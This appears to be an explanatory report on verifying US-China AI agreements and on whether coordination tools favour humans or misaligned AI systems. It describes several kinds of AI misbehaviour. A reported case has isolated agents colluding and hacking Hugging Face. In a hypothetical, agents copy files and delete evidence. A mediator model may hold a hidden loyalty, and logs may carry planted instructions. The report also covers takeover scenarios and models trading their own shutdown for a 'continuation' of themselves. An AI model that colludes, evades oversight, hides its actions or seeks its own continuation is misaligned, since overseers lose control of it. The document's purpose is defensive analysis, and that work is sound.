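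Five days after the Shenzhen meeting, Shih and colleagues, a group of Chinese and Western researchers, published a paper on verifying AI agreements between the two countries. They group the methods into oversight-based, proof-based and infrastructure-based verification, and examine how to turn broad goals into checkable claims, which has not yet been done for the Shenzhen pledge. They describe the methods as complementary, with some much more mature than others. They also call for further testing, and for talks with public authorities and industry about which arrangements both countries could accept.

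### The dispute over chips

Hardware features that could verify a treaty are already part of a trade conflict. Since 2022 the United States has restricted China's access to advanced AI chips, and smugglers have tried to get around the rules. In May 2025, members of Congress introduced the Chip Security Act, which would require exported advanced chips to include a way to check their location.

In July 2025, China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia to explain alleged security risks in the H20, a chip the company had designed for the Chinese market. The regulator cited American calls for tracking features. Nvidia denied that its chips contained back doors or kill switches, but Chinese authorities discouraged companies from buying the H20.

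The United States presents location checks on chips as a way to enforce its own law, but China could see them as foreign monitoring devices inside its data centres. A kill switch would worry China more, since the United States could use it in a conflict. FlexHEG's open designs and shared control are meant to address these concerns, but an American rule that applied only to exported chips would provide neither.

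In November, three days before the leaders met in Shenzhen, the US Commerce Department further limited China's access to advanced chips, including those that Chinese customers rent in data centres abroad. According to AsiaOne, Bessent said the H200, Nvidia's second-tier AI chip, was still the best China could buy with a licence, and that China had ordered few while it developed its own chips.

If China relies increasingly on domestic chips, American features inside Nvidia's products will cover a shrinking share of China's computing power. Verification would then have to work on both countries' hardware. Network taps and power meters suit this better because inspectors can attach them to chips from any manufacturer. Inspectors would also need access to Chinese chip factories to check that the register was complete, and China might consider those factories even more sensitive than its data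 centres.

Reliable verification could help settle the dispute. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* argues that if the United States could see how exported chips were used, it could allow harmless uses instead of banning sales to whole countries. American companies would sell more chips and China would get better ones, so both sides have a commercial reason to accept some monitoring. But the current restrictions are also meant to preserve an American lead, and proof of peaceful use would not protect that lead.

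### Can verification replace trust?

Several writers argue that the two countries don't need to trust each other. Wagman's *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI* (2026) proposes a pact with shared warning signs and enforceable brakes. The University of Technology Sydney's *The US and China cannot slow the AI race* (2026) argues that the United States has a security interest in making AI safer even if it neither trusts China nor slows down. Some Chinese scholars, including Dong in *Safety of AI needs proof, not promises* (2026), also favour evidence over assurances.

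An article in Lawfare gives a technical version of this argument, in which the two states check each other's compliance by computing on private data. This would work well for testing whether a declared model meets a standard. But it can't rule out another model at an undeclared site, so the states would still need inspectors, chip records or spies.

The opposing view is that neither state will accept the other's equipment or people in its most important facilities. Lim and Kok (2026), in *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety*, say mistrust and accusations of AI theft are obstacles even to a system for reporting incidents. The Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* likewise describes the talks as vulnerable to concerns about intent, access, verification and security. The H20 dispute supports this view, as does the 2022 American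 decision to stop approving new telecoms equipment from the Chinese company Huawei.

These examples involve products that one side made and the other had to trust largely without checking. The two states could instead design verification equipment together and take random samples apart, as with the equipment for inspecting warheads and missile factories. But the inside of an AI data centre is more sensitive than a factory gate, and a device attached to a network could do far more damage if it contained a back door.

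Verification reduces each government's need to trust the other's intentions, but both must still trust the equipment and inspectors. Whether this is an improvement depends on how much harm the equipment could do if it failed. A power meter that sends out only one number a day exposes very little, but a guarantee processor that reads everything and can stop the chip would have to be far more secure. If both states are reluctant, they could start with chip counts, meters and interviews, though a determined cheater would be more likely to escape detection.

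How much the two countries would accept also depends on how much they want a deal. Trump has resisted curbs on AI partly to protect the American lead, and the leader would give up more under a cap than the country trying to catch up. *A Path Forward on AI Safety for the United States and China* (Sheehan, 2026) discusses a more modest approach, "AI safety in parallel", in which each country would work on the safety of its own systems. This needs no inspectors, but it gives neither side proof that the other is holding back.

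A serious accident could change both governments' priorities quickly, as the Cuban missile crisis did for nuclear weapons, but the verification equipment would take longer to develop. Engineers from both countries could begin with a small cluster in a third country that runs only public models and contains no secrets, so a failure would expose nothing valuable. One team could try to hide a training run while the other looked for it, then they could swap roles. Both governments would learn which methods worked against a real attempt to cheat before having to rely on them.

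## Whether the tools help divided humans more than unified AI systems

Engineers from two rival countries would need years to build and test equipment for checking an AI agreement. Many copies of one AI system with a single goal would not need such equipment among themselves. But AI systems with different goals would also have reasons to mistrust each other. They could use the same tools to cooperate, which could widen the cohesion gap between humans and AI systems that the tools are meant to narrow.

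### Why AI systems might coordinate more cheaply

Christiano's ninth reason the strategy-stealing assumption could fail is that actors with explicit values can strike compromises that humans can't. Suppose two AI systems have 10 units of energy and 10 units of land to share. The first values a unit of energy at 2 and a unit of land at 1, and the second does the reverse. If both can state their values as numbers, they will quickly find that the first should take all the energy and the second all the land, which gives each of them 20. Two human groups that can't describe their values so precisely might split everything evenly, and each would then get only 5 × 2 + 5 × 1 = 15.

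In *trade or merge?*, Wei Dai (2008) compared two AIs with two corporations, which can cooperate by trading or, more closely, by merging. Corporations that trade have to bargain and enforce contracts, and they miss some opportunities because each has information the other lacks. Merging avoids some of these problems but makes it harder to ensure that managers and staff serve the owners. Dai suggested that merging might be much more attractive for AIs, which could do it by creating a third AI to pursue their combined goals.

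Two AI systems might replace themselves with a joint successor in stages. They would agree on a design, build the successor somewhere both could watch, hand over their resources gradually, and finally shut themselves down. If their goals differed, they would run into many of the same problems as human rivals. Each would have to check that the other had shut down all its copies and had not given the successor a hidden loyalty.

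The economist Robin Hanson had argued that humans could live safely among far more capable robots if the robots kept the peace among themselves with the same laws they applied to humans. In a later post, *Strategic implications of AIs’ ability to coordinate at low cost*, Dai replies that AIs able to merge would not need such laws. Dai also concludes that an AI that allows humans to switch it off or change it seemingly couldn't merge with one that doesn't, so this safety feature could leave humanity's own AI systems outside the strongest coalitions.

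### What humans could do instead

Christiano suggests that humans could use simpler methods, such as lotteries, equal division and voting, which don't require anyone to express their values as numbers. In the example with energy and land, equal division wastes a quarter of the possible value, but a one-off loss like this matters little.

Lotteries depend more on enforcement. In the original dispute over 100 units, A and B could agree to a draw that gives A everything with probability 0.6 and B everything otherwise. Before the draw, this is worth 60 to A and 40 to B, which is 10 more than each expects from a war. After the draw, the loser has nothing and would attack, because a war is still worth 50 to A or 30 to B. Preventing this with deposits would require more than 50 units from A and more than 30 from B. A group that loses an important vote may face the same temptation.

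Christiano also points out that a majority can stop a minority. The 99 human groups could want completely different futures and still agree to block an AI with 1% of the resources. This seems the most convincing reply, because it removes most of the bargaining over values. But the groups would still have to find out which systems were misaligned, and each would prefer that the others use their resources to stop them.

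### Reasons to doubt that AI systems would be unified

Sceptics question whether AIs will have explicit values to combine. Nobody can read the goals of today's neural networks from their weights. An AI that inspected another's weights might learn little about its goals, just as a diplomat would learn little from a rival's brain scan. One reply is that AIs could negotiate over a successor without describing their goals precisely, but humans can negotiate that way too.

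Copies of the same AI system may not cooperate with each other. If a company copied one mathematician's mind a billion times and put the copies to work for different employers, they would think alike, but many might side with their employers. But a developer can send the same update to millions of copies of a model at once, which no human organisation can do with its members.

A third objection is that AIs might not need to coordinate to take over. Spanish conquistadors seized much of the Americas while fighting each other. If each AI system were far more capable than its human opponents, humans could lose to a divided group of AIs, and better agreements among humans might come too late to matter.

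### How well models coordinate in experiments

In *Zero-Shot Coordination among LLM Agents*, Hayler, Chirra and colleagues (2026) tested models in small games whose players could not agree on anything beforehand. In one game, Alice sees either a cat or a dog and Bob has to guess which. A correct guess earns the pair 10 points and a wrong one loses them 10. Alice can give up 5 points to remove a wall so that Bob sees the animal, which guarantees a total of 5. She can also signal with a light without giving up any points. This earns 10 points if both know which animal the light stands for. If they don't, Bob is right only half the time and the average score is zero.

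Many leading models took the risk. Gemini 3 Pro switched the light on for a cat, while GPT-5.2 treated it as naturally meaning a dog. Two much smaller models, Qwen3-14B and OLMo-3-32B, usually removed the wall.

Hayler and colleagues then told the models that they were playing with an identical copy. This made the results worse, although it could have helped, since a copy should find the same code natural. GPT-5.2 went from removing the wall about 75% of the time to about 5%. The rest of the time, it switched the light on regardless of which animal it saw, so Bob learned nothing from the light.

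A short set of written principles against choices that relied on an arbitrary convention worked better. It reduced failures in six of the nine games for Grok 4.1 Fast and five for GPT-5.2, but it also made the models too cautious in games where they could have developed a convention as they played.

These games show that copies don't automatically act as one when they can't communicate. But agents may find ways to communicate. ITPro's *Six things OpenAI learned about AI from the Hugging Face incident* and Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) report that 1,200 OpenAI agents that were meant to be isolated collaborated in July 2026, and that the company did not know for a week what they had done.

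It is less clear why the agents cooperated. In *Identity, Incentives, and Cooperative Behavior for AI*, Perrault and Wilder (2026) note that such agents might value their group's success for its own sake, or might help copies only because the copies share their goals. In the second case, they would stop cooperating if their interests diverged.

To separate such motives, Perrault and Wilder put three models in a simulated economy. Each model had to earn credits to cover its running costs and would be shut down permanently if its balance fell below zero. It then chose between options that set the work and pay for itself and another model. GPT-5.6 Sol often accepted its own shutdown if this gave a "continuation" of itself 10,000 extra credits, but almost never did so for a "fork", even though the two descriptions were otherwise identical.

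Claude Fable 5.1 valued nearly every other model's credits as highly as its own, whether or not the other model was a copy. The researchers then told the models that they were in an evaluation that would run many times and be scored by the average number of credits. Fable began to favour its copies, while Sol and the Chinese model GLM 5.3 cooperated less. Perrault and Wilder warn that small changes in framing can greatly change how current models behave, but expect future models to have more stable attitudes.

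Differences between developers could also divide AI systems. In *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (2026), four leading Anthropic models cooperated about 70% of the time, while OpenAI's two newest small models cooperated between 1.5% and 6.3% of the time. For comparison, people cooperate about 37% of the time in one-off prisoner's dilemmas. A model's developer explained more of the variation in cooperation than its size or reasoning ability did.

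Larger groups bring further problems. *Emergent Coordination in Multi-Agent Language Models* (2025) tested groups of ten agents in a guessing game and found some coordination, which varied by model. Seemingly inconsistent feedback confused some agents because they didn't account for the others changing their guesses too.

Models can also benefit from the kinds of tools that help humans. *GT-HarmBench* (Cobben, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models on 1,535 high-stakes scenarios based on games such as the prisoner's dilemma. The models failed to choose the socially beneficial action in 39% of cases. Changes to the game, such as contracts with penalties or a trusted mediator, improved the outcomes by up to 31%. Current models are therefore far from perfectly unified, but developers, or the models themselves, might be able to unify them much more with better instructions and institutions.

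### Who gains more

If the misaligned systems are copies with one goal, they have no rivalry for the tools to reduce, so only humans gain. If the systems have different goals, they gain too. In the opening growth example, an AI with 1% of the world's resources grew by 10% a year and humans grew by 5%, because humans kept losing resources to failed deals. Suppose the tools eliminate all of the losses that rivalry causes among AI systems and half of the humans' losses, which raises human growth to 7.5%. The figures below are invented, but they show how much the result depends on how divided the AI systems were initially.

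| AI systems | AI growth without tools | AI growth with tools | AI share after a century without tools | AI share after a century with tools |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copies with one goal | 10% | 10% | 51% | 9% |
| Systems with minor rivalries | 8% | 10% | 14% | 9% |
| Systems with serious rivalries | 6% | 10% | 3% | 9% |

The tools help humans in the first two cases, even though the AI systems also gain in the second. In the third case, the tools more than triple the AI systems' share. The outcome depends on whether the tools speed up human growth by more than AI growth.

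Whether the tools help divided humans more than unified AI systems depends partly on whether AIs can check each other's goals more easily than humans can check each other's promises. If AIs learned to read goals from model weights, they could form coalitions that no human alliance could match. But humans could use the same method to identify misaligned systems, if they had it too and could trust its results.

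Whether a tool helps humans more also depends on who can use it. Secure multiparty computation and smart contracts need only software and a network, so a hidden AI system could probably use them as easily as a company could, and faster. Inspecting a data centre or a chip factory requires physical access and, usually, a government's permission. As long as humans control these places, physical verification should help them more than it helps misaligned AIs, but it is also the slowest of these tools to set up.

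AI systems that needed enforceable agreements might also have a reason to preserve courts and contracts, which would partly restore the protection Hanson hoped for. Humans could then make deals with some of the AIs. A unified system would have much less reason to offer humans a deal.

### An illustration with three developers

In a hypothetical example, three rival AI developers, X, Y and Z, have each caught AI agents copying files without permission and deleting the evidence. Each keeps its incident logs secret because they reveal weaknesses in its systems. The developers want to find out whether the same misaligned system is active at all three companies and, if so, to stop it together.

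The developers begin by comparing records. Each turns its logs into a list of items that are easy to match, such as suspicious files and the internet addresses that the agents contacted. They then use secure multiparty computation to find out only how many items appear on all three lists. Exchanging hashes of the items would be unsafe because there are only about 4.3 billion IPv4 addresses, so a rival could hash them all and look for matches.

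Suppose the three companies find 11 matches. This is suspicious, but the matches could come from a harmless program that they all use. Finding none would also be inconclusive, because a capable system could use different files and addresses at each company.

The developers therefore load their full logs into a shared language model inside secure hardware at a neutral site, and limit its answer to "same system", "different systems" or "unclear". The model can look for similarities in behaviour that exact matching would miss. However, the misaligned system may have written parts of the logs, so it could have hidden instructions to the model in them.

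Suppose the model answers "same system", and the developers think there is a 50% chance that it is right. To contain the system, all three must disconnect the affected machines for a week, which costs each of them 10 units. If any developer fails to do so, the system survives and costs each of them 40. A developer that keeps working while the others stop also wins 15 units' worth of their customers. It can expect

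15 − 0.5 × 40 = −5

which is better than losing 10. All three reason this way, so nobody disconnects anything and each expects to lose 20.

Better evidence could solve this problem without any enforcement. If the developers were certain that the model was right, one that kept working would expect 15 − 40 = −25, so each would prefer to disconnect as long as the others did. If the probability that the model is right is below 62.5%, the developers need a way to bind themselves. At 50%, a deposit of just over 5 units each would remove the incentive to keep working.

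But a deposit doesn't help a developer that disconnects alone, so each developer also installs a short control program that the others can read. The programs disconnect the machines only if all three programs are in place. When the secure hardware signs the answer "same system", the programs can act within seconds.

| Step | What stays slow | What still rests on trust |
|---|---|---|
| Comparing records | Agreeing on a common format for the logs | That each developer included every incident, and that the misaligned system did not alter the logs |
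| Asking a shared model | Choosing the model, the question and the site | The chip's maker, the site's guards and the model's judgement |
| Binding themselves | Persuading three boards to let a program interrupt their business | That the control programs cover every affected machine |
| Acting | Searching the machines, restoring services and warning customers and governments | That the others really disconnected, and that no copies are running elsewhere |

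The developers could do most of the slow work before any incident. With the formats, model and control programs ready, they might get from the first comparison to disconnection in a few hours, rather than the months they might need if they started from nothing. If the misaligned system were made up of copies with a single goal, it would need none of these agreements, although the copies would still have to find and communicate with each other.

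### When the mediator has the same fault

The developers' shared model is itself an AI system, and it could have the same fault as the system it is meant to detect. Similar training might have given both the same goals, or somebody might have given the model a hidden loyalty. It could then falsely output "different systems", and the secure hardware would still sign the result. This objection is serious because it applies to most uses of AI as a mediator or auditor.

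Models can fail together without being disloyal. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) studied more than 350 models. On one leaderboard of multiple-choice questions, two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with 33% for random guessing. One pair, from Google and a company called Writer, did so 99.87% of the time, although the researchers knew of no public connection between them.

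More accurate models also shared more of their errors, even when they came from different developers. When Kim and colleagues used one model to grade others, it overrated models less accurate than itself because it marked shared mistakes as correct. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) found a similar link between accuracy and shared errors, and warns that people will rely more on AI oversight as mistakes become harder to detect.

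An obvious remedy is to use two models from different families. To see how much this helps, let p₁ and p₂ be the chances that each model accepts a false claim, and let ρ measure how strongly their errors are correlated. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give the chance that both accept it as

p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂))

If two models each accepted 20% of false claims and their errors were independent, both would accept the same 4% of false claims. With a correlation of 0.36 between their errors, that share would be 9.8% (0.04 + 0.36 × 0.16). Reducing the correlation to 0.26 would lower the share only to 8.2%.

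Gorbett and colleagues found a similarly small benefit in tests of 15 open models. They trained simple classifiers to read from each model's internal activity whether the model treated a claim as true. With one type of classifier, choosing models from different families reduced the correlation from 0.36 to 0.26, but shared acceptance of false claims fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another type, it rose slightly. For ordinary mistakes, at least, a more accurate auditor from the same family could therefore be a better choice than a less accurate one from a different family. Using a different family may help more against deliberate deception, since models from different developers seem less likely to have the same hidden loyalty.

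The danger is greater if every side relies on the same model. If X, Y and Z used copies of one AI analyst that misses a misaligned system 10% of the time, and the copies made identical mistakes, all three would miss it together 10% of the time. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compares this dependence to planting one crop variety in every field, which leaves the whole harvest vulnerable to one disease. If many decision-makers consult the same three to five models, their opinions are worth much less than the same number of independent opinions.

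The developers can catch some shared errors without knowing the right answers by asking each model about a claim and its opposite. If two models both accept that one number is below another and that it is above it, they must share an error. In Gorbett and colleagues' tests, up to 37% of the claims that two models both accepted were false, and this check could prove a rate of at least 11%. The check can't detect models that are consistently wrong, and a deceptive model would avoid contradicting itself.

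The developers could also mix invented logs with known answers into the real ones to test whether the model recognises a shared system. People could review a random sample of its answers. For important decisions, several models could check the logs, and people could investigate if any one of them answers "same system", though this would produce more false alarms.

Tools that need no AI judgement are less exposed to misaligned AI. Ordinary software, not a language model, counted the 11 matches, and the developers could keep that software short enough for their own engineers to check. Misaligned systems might still attack these tools, for example through AI codebreaking, but they couldn't corrupt the result just by being persuasive. The same is true of inspectors counting chips, or of bubble detectors behind a warhead. Rivals who fear that all capable AI systems share a fault should therefore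 use AI mainly to find evidence that people or simple programs can check, though they will lose some of the speed that made AI mediators attractive.

### Cartels, coups and tools that favour defenders

The tools could also help humans who want to harm other humans. Forethought still argues for developing some of these tools. Competition pushes AI companies to race ahead even if they would all prefer to be cautious, and better coordination would help them slow down together. Forethought also expects people to build such tools anyway because they are so useful. Careful developers who start early can influence which versions spread and aim for versions that favour defenders.

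It is still uncertain which versions those are. Forethought considers the risk low for open facilitation of group decisions and for widely available software that looks for weaknesses in an institution's rules. It also proposes AI systems that would compare an institution's confidential records with its public statements. It cites the British Post Office scandal, in which the Horizon computer system led to hundreds of wrongful prosecutions, as the kind of harm that better oversight could prevent.

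Confidential tools are more dangerous. Members of a price-fixing cartel want proof that the others are keeping their prices high, but sharing detailed sales figures would also help a cheating member target the others' customers. An AI auditor that reads everyone's figures and reports only whether anybody cheated would give them that proof without the risk.

An officer who asks colleagues to join a coup may be arrested. With secure multiparty computation, 30 officers could learn only whether at least 20 of them were willing to join. If fewer than 20 were, nobody would find out who had said yes. But employees of an AI company could use the same calculation to find out whether enough of them would report a dangerous project together.

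The effect on the balance of power is hard to predict. Forethought notes that small groups with clear interests can often coordinate more easily already, so tools that make coordination easier could help large, scattered groups catch up. But it expects businesses to adopt many of the tools sooner than governments, and wealthy users to benefit first if the tools need a lot of computing power. It also warns that automated agreements could encourage selfishness by replacing social ties that reward people for behaving well.

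Less secrecy would help against cartels and coups, but it also has a downside. Forethought describes this trade-off for software that matches people with shared interests. If their data are too visible, governments and companies can use them for surveillance, but if the data are completely private, criminals can find each other safely.

The three developers face this trade-off too, because a secret agreement among competitors to stop work at the same time looks very much like a cartel. They could ask a regulator to run one of the servers that compare their logs. With secret sharing, the regulator could not read the logs on its own, but it would know when a comparison was happening. If the calculation required its server, the developers couldn't secretly reuse the system to fix prices. But the regulator could also block a comparison, so the developers would have to trust it to keep the server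 running in an emergency.
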